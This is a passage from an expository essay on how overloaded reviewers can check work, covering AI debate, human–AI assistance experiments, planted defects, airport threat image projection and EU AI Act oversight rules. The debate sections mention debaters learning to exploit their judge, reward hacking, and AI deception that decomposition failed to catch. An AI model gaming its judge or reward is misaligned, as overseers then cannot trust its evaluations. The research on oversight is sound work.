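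bits, or binary digits. That is 13 bits for 1,000 steps and 23 for a million, so making the work a thousand times longer adds only ten bits to the judge's reading.

The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and steps as simple as those in a computer circuit, which the judge can check without any other knowledge. A step in a legal argument may depend on 40 pages of facts, so a reviewer would need time to get oriented before she could judge it. The theory also leaves out the judge's own mistakes, such as the wrong answers a hurried person may give. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgement as a black box that answers yes or no to each question, and looks for debates that need few answers.

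### Errors that neither side can locate

The saving disappears if the opponent can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater splits a problem into many parts, one of which has a wrong answer, and neither side can work out which one in a feasible amount of time.

Prime numbers provide an example. A fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without revealing its factors, which can take far longer to find. Suppose a debater claims that such a number is prime. He divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no actual factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. The opponent can show that the conclusion is wrong but can't say which range to check.

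Most arguments have no such test, so the judge has only the opponent's claim that there is a flaw somewhere. If she accepts that claim, a dishonest debater can make it against any long argument, even a sound one. But if she requires the opponent to locate the flaw, a dishonest debater can win by hiding it well.

In the proposed remedy, prover-estimator debate, the second debater estimates how likely each part is to be right instead of having to name the wrong one. If one of 1,000 parts is wrong and nobody can tell which, an honest estimate is 99.9% for each, and the estimates together still imply one error. The case for this method is mathematical and leaves open how well people would judge such a debate.

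### What human judges have gained from debate

Experiments with debate have had mixed results, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study found that debate without such hidden information did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

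Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, with each side taking three turns of at most 100 words. Each person in the main debate group judged one debate, and the group's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In another group, a single adviser argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

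The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started well below 50%, so guessing at random afterwards would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the final gap.

Group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Voting may be worthwhile for important decisions, but an office without the resources to review each item properly once will struggle to review it several times.

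AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models showed no comparable gain. Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues have one model offer a solution, another criticise it, the first reply, and a judge decide. They describe the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted. They also cite a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

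These gains could shrink as the gap in ability between overseers and the systems they review widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and others on four oversight games. For a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the system under review grew stronger.

### Simply consulting the model

An oversight method can easily beat an adviser who is wrong half the time. In practice, a reviewer can usually ask a model that is right much more often, so a harder test is whether the method beats simply consulting that model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no published experiment in which a method had passed this test with human judges and a leading model.

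In the most encouraging earlier result, from Bowman and others in 2022, people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the model or people on their own. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual exam questions, people took an average of 4.52 turns when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they didn't. They did best when they had no conversation at all. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so these results don't prove that talking to the model did harm. But they provide little evidence that people exposed the model's errors by questioning it.

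Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This is enough to beat both the model alone and the person alone. If the model is right 75% of the time and a reviewer knows a random 20% of the answers for certain, she gets 80% right without finding any flaw in the model's reasoning. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same knowledge adds only 0.2 points. The explanation doesn't fit Bowman's other task, which gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to read in that time. In that task, the number of turns was unrelated to accuracy.

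Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. All of them could chat with a model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not detectably different from the model's accuracy. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

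The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave final estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

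The group with the research questions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying every answer from the model would have scored 75%, higher than either group as a whole, even though each participant spent about 16 hours on research.

Better assistance might have worked. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The model is also several generations old, and Recchia and colleagues note that they didn't test stronger methods such as debates with several turns.

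### How help can strengthen a favoured answer

Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even on the 12 questions it had got wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have believed the answer in the first place because of automation bias.

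Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but often not much. Suppose a non-expert reviewer thinks the model has a 75% chance of being right, and she would find a contradiction in 20% of wrong answers and in no right ones. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise only to 79%. Across all the wrong answers, her average confidence should fall to 63%, because it drops to zero in the one case in five where she finds a contradiction. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they seem to have given too much weight to finding nothing.

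Decomposition can strengthen a favoured answer in a similar way. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which people chose the better of two replies to a user worried about how streaming had changed writing. All three unaided raters picked the reply the user had preferred. For three other raters, a model split the comparison into smaller questions and filled in answers that favoured the other reply, and all three picked that one. The aided raters took 57 to 347 seconds and the unaided raters took 27 to 80, so a log of time per item would have made the aided review look more careful.

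### Showing evidence without a verdict

Assistance from a model can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching the model's errors. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) therefore recommends looking separately at cases where the model is right and where it is wrong.

Jain and colleagues did this in DeepMind's study of fact-checking. Raters judged whether single sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same job by searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning about each claim. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

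The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw search results and quotations but no reasoning or verdict. No other form of help brought a detectable improvement. Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict did better when the fact-checker was right and worse when it was wrong. A simple form of debate, with one report arguing for each verdict, made no detectable difference. It gave raters twice as much text as any other form of help, and they may have ignored it.

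With majority votes from raters who saw the quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which is 3.6 points higher than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues describe this as one of the few demonstrations that people and AI together can do better than either alone on a realistic task where AI outperforms people. Some of the gain may not carry over to new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Many of these raters may also have had practice from earlier rounds. In a later round, practised raters no longer benefited from the quotations, and seeing the full report with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

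Xu et al. and Shi et al. tested other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception by an AI system. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 (could be chance) |
| Two possible answers with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 (could be chance) |
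| Up to three possible answers with explanations (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions, many already answered (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The first two rows cover only questions the AI was unsure about. Shi and colleagues included questions that it got confidently wrong, which may explain why their raters did so much worse when the AI erred. It is unclear from their records whether people were randomly assigned to the different kinds of help, so differences between the groups may also have contributed. The pattern is still worrying, because a reviewer can improve on the AI's answer only if she can correct it when it is wrong.

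Offering alternatives did not solve this. In a test of spotting lies, raters who chose from a list of answers picked the right one only 11% of the time when the AI preferred a wrong one, even though the answers were in random order and the screen did not show the AI's preference.

Xu and colleagues found that decomposition raised accuracy by 10 points on fact-finding questions, 25 on long stories and 18 on very hard exam questions, but made no difference on three tests of deception. They suggest that the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation but did not cover whether the AI was behaving deceptively. An insurance reviewer could have the same problem if she checked every invoice against its own photographs and never noticed that a firm had used the same photographs for two claims.

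People can still answer some questions that the models get wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided raters were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of questions. Someone who always knew which answer to use could have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. But it is hard to know when to prefer the human answer. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, and even the best rule for choosing between the answers in each combination did slightly worse on average than relying on whichever source was better overall.

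### Finding the error itself

Most of these experiments count a reviewer as correct if she rejects a wrong answer, even if she objected to a step that was sound. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of datasets that lets researchers test separately whether a reviewer notices that a solution is flawed and whether she identifies the flaw. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts marked the solutions as correct or flawed, and for most of the flawed ones they recorded where the error was or what was wrong.

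Models that were about equally good at spotting flawed solutions differed in how well they explained the flaws. On 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to hard science questions, GPT-4o told the two apart about as well as several other models but was worse at identifying the error. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. In medicine, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician did so in 34%.

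The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of these, and human experts did so for 26%. These percentages are rough, because experts often disagreed about how to describe an error and an AI model decided whether two descriptions matched. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

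The distinction matters for debate because the 1,000-step example works only if the opponent names the right step. If the opponent correctly senses an error but points to the wrong step, the judge checks a sound step and the flawed argument wins.

### Whether help reduces the work

Help saves a reviewer time only if judging it takes less time than the work it replaces. Suppose an AI critic reads the insurance office's 60 daily reports, three of which are defective. It finds the real flaw in 80% of defective reports and raises a false concern about 20% of sound ones. The reviewer then has about 14 criticisms to check, of which two or three are right. Checking them at ten minutes each takes her less than two and a half hours. If the critic questions something in every report, checking takes ten hours, and she will have to skim the criticisms as she once skimmed the reports.

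A human check on the critic may also add little. Shi and colleagues cite results for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2024 to criticise code. Individual reviewers performed better with its help, but no better than CriticGPT did alone.

Studies of assistance seldom show that it saves time. The DeepMind raters judged about 25 sentences an hour in the first round, without help, and about 14 in the second, when most of them had help. The second round used harder sentences, so the help may not have caused the slowdown. The clearest time saving came from leaving 85% of the sentences to the AI. In the study by Shi and colleagues, spending much more time per question did not consistently go with higher accuracy.

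Few experiments impose the time limits that overloaded reviewers face. Bowman's story task allowed five minutes, and Wen and colleagues' passage task allowed three. Carro and colleagues kept their debates short to hold people's attention, but each participant judged only one debate. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had about 20 minutes to research each question, nearly as long as a full check takes in the insurance office.

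We therefore learn more from these experiments about reviewers who lack knowledge than about reviewers who lack time. Reviewers who lack both would probably defer to the AI even more, since people become more complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Researchers could test whether assistance helps overloaded reviewers by giving assisted and unassisted reviewers the same queue and the same total time, including time spent reading the assistance.

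## Designing review so that it depends less on surface features

An organisation can also help an overloaded reviewer without using AI, by changing how much work she gets, which items she examines closely and what she must produce before she decides.

### Reducing the load

Limits such as arXiv's two papers a month and fees such as the patent office's charge for repeat requests reduce the number of submissions. They are cheap to run, but they affect good and bad work alike. A deposit that the office returns on approval is more selective. If a reviewer rejects 70% of weak submissions and 10% of sound ones, a $20 deposit costs a weak submitter $14 on average and a sound one $2. However, if she judges by presentation, people lose their deposits for untidy work rather than weak work. An office that keeps the deposits also makes money by rejecting submissions.

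Discouraging bad submissions doesn't always reduce the load. The lead developer of curl was busier than ever after the worthless security reports stopped.

Reviewers need less time to orient themselves in smaller items, so they can spend more of their time finding defects. The risk is that nobody checks how the parts fit together, as happened with DataFusion's series of patches.

Giving reviewers more time per item directly addresses the shortage of time, but it is the most expensive option. The fullest estimate of whether it is worth the money concerns secondary drug patents, which cover features such as dosage. Frakes and Wasserman considered giving US examiners 50% more time for each of the roughly 23,400 applications for such patents received annually, which would cost about $20 million a year.

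The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that so few patents reach court that it may be cheaper to let judges deal with the bad ones. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that a year of longer reviews would prevent about 195 disputes, counting each patent in a lawsuit separately, and save $32.2 million in legal costs. That exceeds the $20 million cost of the reviews, but the 95% confidence interval runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so legal savings alone might not cover it.

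Cheaper drugs would matter far more. The extra time would lower the share of these patents that examiners grant by 12.8 percentage points, and the last patent on an average drug would expire 162 days sooner. Courts would have achieved about two thirds of that speedup anyway, which leaves 52 days. Across the 119 drugs approved in a typical year, this adds up to 16.9 years of earlier generic competition. If generics halved prices, buyers would save $3.9 billion in today's money.

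Most of that $3.9 billion would be a transfer from drug companies to patients and insurers. The net gain to society, which comes from people buying more of the drugs at lower prices, is about $90 million. That is still several times the cost of the extra hours, but companies that expect to earn less may develop fewer drugs. Frakes and Wasserman calculate a loss of between 0.15 and 1.1 new drugs a year, depending on which earlier study of the industry they use. At the high end, the loss would cancel out the buyers' savings if each missing drug was worth $3.5 billion after research costs. It would cancel out the $90 million net gain even if each drug was worth far less.

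The study therefore makes a good case that giving patent examiners more time would help them catch bad patents at a modest cost. It doesn't settle whether this would be good for medicine overall, because invalid patents may help fund research, though granting them is a poor way to do so.

Better review might itself reduce reviewers' workload. If companies cut their filings in proportion to their chances of success, they would submit about 937 fewer of these applications a year and save $25.5 million in fees and legal work.

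### Choosing what to check closely

An office that can't add review hours can still choose how to use the ones it has. Suppose 1,000 damage reports contain 40 visible defects, such as wrong totals, and 20 silent ones, such as invented invoices. A quick pass takes five minutes per report and finds 36 of the visible defects but none of the silent ones. A full check takes 25 minutes per report and, to keep the arithmetic simple, is assumed to find every defect.

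| Plan | Hours | Defects found, of 60 | Chance of catching an invented invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass over all 1,000 | 83 | 36 | 0% |
| Quick pass over all, full check of a random 100 | 125 | 38.4 | 10% |
| Full check of a random 300, nothing else | 125 | 18 | 30% |
| Full check of all 1,000 | 417 | 60 | 100% |

Adding the random checks takes 42 hours and turns up only 2.4 more defects, but it also raises the chance of catching a firm that invents an invoice from zero to 10%. With the savings and penalty in the earlier inspection game, a firm that invents an invoice would exactly break even at that chance. Any larger penalty would leave it worse off on average, provided firms can't predict which reports will get the full check.

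The office can also use the random checks to estimate how much the quick pass misses. One batch turns up only two or three defects, too few for a useful estimate. After ten batches, the office would have found about 24 defects in 1,000 full checks, and could say with reasonable confidence that the quick pass misses between 15 and 36 defects per thousand reports.

Risk-based triage reserves full checks for the 100 reports that seem most likely to be defective. This can work much better than choosing reports at random if the risk score uses information that firms can't easily polish, such as how often their earlier reports failed a full check. If half of the silent defects were in the 100 highest-scoring reports, full checks would find ten of them, compared with two in a random 100.

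Triage can also do worse than random selection if the score relies on the same surface features as the quick pass. Suppose the 100 reports it flags contain the 36 visible defects that the quick pass finds anyway, but only one silent defect, because firms that invent invoices take care over presentation. Full checks on those reports then add one defect, instead of the 2.4 expected from a random 100. Triage would still look better, because 37 of the 100 flagged reports are defective, against six in a random 100. A manager who compared those rates would probably abandon the random checks.

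A score trained on past rejections is likely to miss defects that a quick read doesn't reveal, because hurried reviewers rejected work for the defects they could see. Full checks of randomly chosen work supply the missing examples of hidden defects, so it is worth keeping some random checks even when the score seems to work, as the US audit regulator does.

### Planting defects

Reviewers search less carefully when they expect to find nothing. An organisation can change that expectation by adding planted defects, which are known faults, to the queue. The reviewer in the earlier stopping-rule example doesn't open an item if she believes only 2% are defective. Adding 32 planted defects to 1,000 reports raises the rate to 5%. She now spends 3.6 minutes on each report and finds about half of the 20 real defects.

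Most of the work that planted defects require is the reviewer's search, which now takes her about 60 hours. Planted defects can therefore help a reviewer who chooses to stop too soon, but they do little for one whose quota already fixes her time per item. They also work only while the reviewer can't tell them from real defects.

Laboratory results for planted targets are encouraging but limited. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Mixing 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, into 150 ordinary searches raised detection in the ordinary searches from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students were quicker to look at shapes resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often, but didn't look at more of the display.

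When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. An office that plants only wrong totals shouldn't expect its reviewers to find more fake invoices. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from expecting more targets, and that feedback alone didn't explain it.

Comparing planted defects with other uses of the same effort is a harder test of their value. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared them with having two people read every image, as an Australian screening service does. In their alternative, one person read each image, and the freed capacity went to planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, both hits and false alarms rose, and readers seemed no better at telling tumours from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a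 clinical trial. Only 13 people read images under both arrangements, and they weren't radiologists, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for either. More false alarms can also be worth accepting for more hits when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports plant defects on a large scale through threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener reports a threat, she learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the planted threats.

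In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item.

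The scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch, because screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the items in covert tests (79%). The study had no comparison group without planted images, so it shows that planting images can measure detection, but not that it improves detection.

Scores rose over the four years to around 90%. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. They also warn that screeners who only see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted in it. Covert tests help prevent this by making unplanted threats seem possible.

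Planted images can also be recognizable as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% to be flawed or unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 8% for items the software had placed in bags and much higher for items among loose belongings in a tray.

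These flaws seem to have had little effect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search those images. Threats that were oddly aligned with the objects around them were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

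Planting faults in documents may be harder, because an invented invoice has to fit the claim, the firm and the photographs, whereas a gun looks much the same in any bag. Someone must also make sure that the office never pays a planted claim that a reviewer approves.

### Shorter sessions

Under EU rules, screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. The limit appears to come from research on simple monitoring tasks like Mackworth's dial, and studies of baggage screening support it only in part. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline in performance over a 60-minute simulation, with or without breaks. Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues (2024), in *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*, tested 695 people in sessions of 20 or 30 minutes. As the sessions went on, people answered faster and became more likely to say no target was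 there.

Workload may explain much of the difference. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 airport screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months. Detection held steady when the workload was low or average, but when it was high, screeners sped up and found fewer planted threats as the session went on. An earlier airport study that the paper cites found the same pattern, with detection falling from 94% to 87% after half an hour among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

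Buser and colleagues suggest considering a session limit of 30 or 40 minutes, which would make staffing easier. Their screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of making someone continue for a full hour. Long sessions hurt most when items arrive fast, which is the more useful finding for an overloaded office. A cap on items per minute, which this study didn't test, might therefore help more than limiting session length.

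### Making the reviewer do something first

A reviewer who only has to click "approve" can do so without examining the work. A forcing step requires her to produce something before she decides, such as a reason, a test or her own answer to the question an AI system has already answered.

A hurried patent examiner saves time by granting an application, because only rejections require reasons. Requiring reasons for approvals too would remove that incentive, but reviewers can paste in a standard reason. It would be better to ask a question they can't answer without looking at the evidence. For example, someone reviewing repair invoices could be asked which photograph shows the repair on the largest invoice.

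In experiments on AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing steps reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from the forcing steps, though they may need them least.

Other trials have found little or no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier research, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

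In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task. Before reviewing, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, and others did both or neither. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions worked best, but the only significant difference was between two of these exercises, and none differed significantly from having no exercise. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so asking reviewers which exercise they prefer may be a poor way to choose one.

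A randomised trial with doctors and medical students shows how a forcing step can become a formality. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) had half of the participants complete a checklist after each of ten cases, with questions such as whether they were sure and what the worst case might be. Participants who used the checklist got 2.8 cases right on average, against 3.1 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not take detectably longer, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some just clicked through. Three quarters of the people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. In separate interviews, doctors liked the checklist and felt it helped them.

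Even a step that draws attention to the right place may not change the decision. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments in which people had to pick the object that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. This removed the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, but the misses came back when people then had to decide whether the object they had picked was a target. Similarly, a reviewer who must name the most doubtful item in each report may name the right one and approve it anyway.

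Requiring reviewers to write their own test looks promising for code. In most of the failures in the experiment with silent defects, reviewers ran only generic checks, so the rule would need to name a requirement to test, such as how the program handles refunds. The experiment didn't include such a rule.

Forcing steps also take time from reading. If a step takes two of the insurance reviewer's eight minutes, her chance of finding a defect falls from 80% to 70% on the earlier detection curve. To make up for the lost time, the step would have to make her remaining six minutes a third more productive. An overloaded team would probably do better to reserve such steps for the items where a missed defect would do the most harm.

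### Hiding what shouldn't count

Blinding hides a surface feature so that reviewers can't rely on it. Scientific journals and conferences often hide authors' names, for example. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computing conference in which each paper went to two reviewers who could see the names and two who couldn't. The reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from leading universities. This shows that names influence reviewers, but the influence may not always be a mistake, since a good record is some evidence of good work.

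An office can still use a firm's record as evidence if the reviewer doesn't see it. The software that assigns reports can use the record to decide which ones get a full check, and show the reviewer only the report.

Showing every item in the same plain layout is an easy way to hide format, but it removes headings and tables that sometimes help the reader find things. Length is harder to hide because a reviewer notices how much there is to read. A form with fixed fields limits length, and a leaderboard can correct for it afterwards with style-controlled ranking.

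Reviewers who work with AI can also form their own judgment before seeing all of its output. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence did detectably worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. Accuracy was also slightly lower among raters who saw only the verdict, or evidence without a verdict, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Persuasive detail may therefore do more harm than the verdict alone.

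### Measuring the review itself

The share of known defects that a reviewer misses is a more direct measure of review quality than decisions per hour or agreement between reviewers. Decisions per hour show only whether a team is keeping up, and reviewers who share the same shortcut can agree while missing the same defects. But measuring the miss rate precisely takes more data than managers might expect. If a reviewer finds 80 of 100 planted defects, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%.

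The airport needed about 100 planted images per screener to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones with the minimum reliability that researchers recommend, and nearly twice as many once scores had risen towards the maximum. Decisions about someone's job call for higher reliability, which required several hundred images per screener. If 2% of the insurance reviewer's 60 daily reports were planted, she would need about four months to see 100 of them. A team of ten would see that many in less than two weeks, so managers can use planted defects to assess a team's process long before they can fairly assess one person.

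The office can't judge a reviewer by missed defects alone, because a reviewer who rejects everything misses none. It also needs to know how often she rejects reports that a full check has shown to be sound. It can then calculate the score that Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts. The airport data couldn't be used to measure how often screeners rejected acceptable bags, because many of the bags they rejected broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

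Once pay depends on catching planted defects, reviewers are likely to focus on those in particular, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A second measure that reviewers can't study in advance helps to check whether those scores reflect how well they catch real defects. In airports, covert tests can serve this purpose. An office could have someone with more time re-examine a random sample of decided reports without seeing the original decision.

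### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

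Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or requires anyone to measure how often reviewers miss errors. An organisation might give a trained reviewer ten seconds per case and claim to comply, although a regulator could reply that such oversight isn't effective.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. However, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, having two searchers reduced the extra misses for rare targets in some experiments but not in others. If both people have only ten seconds to check a match, they may well miss the same things.

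Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.
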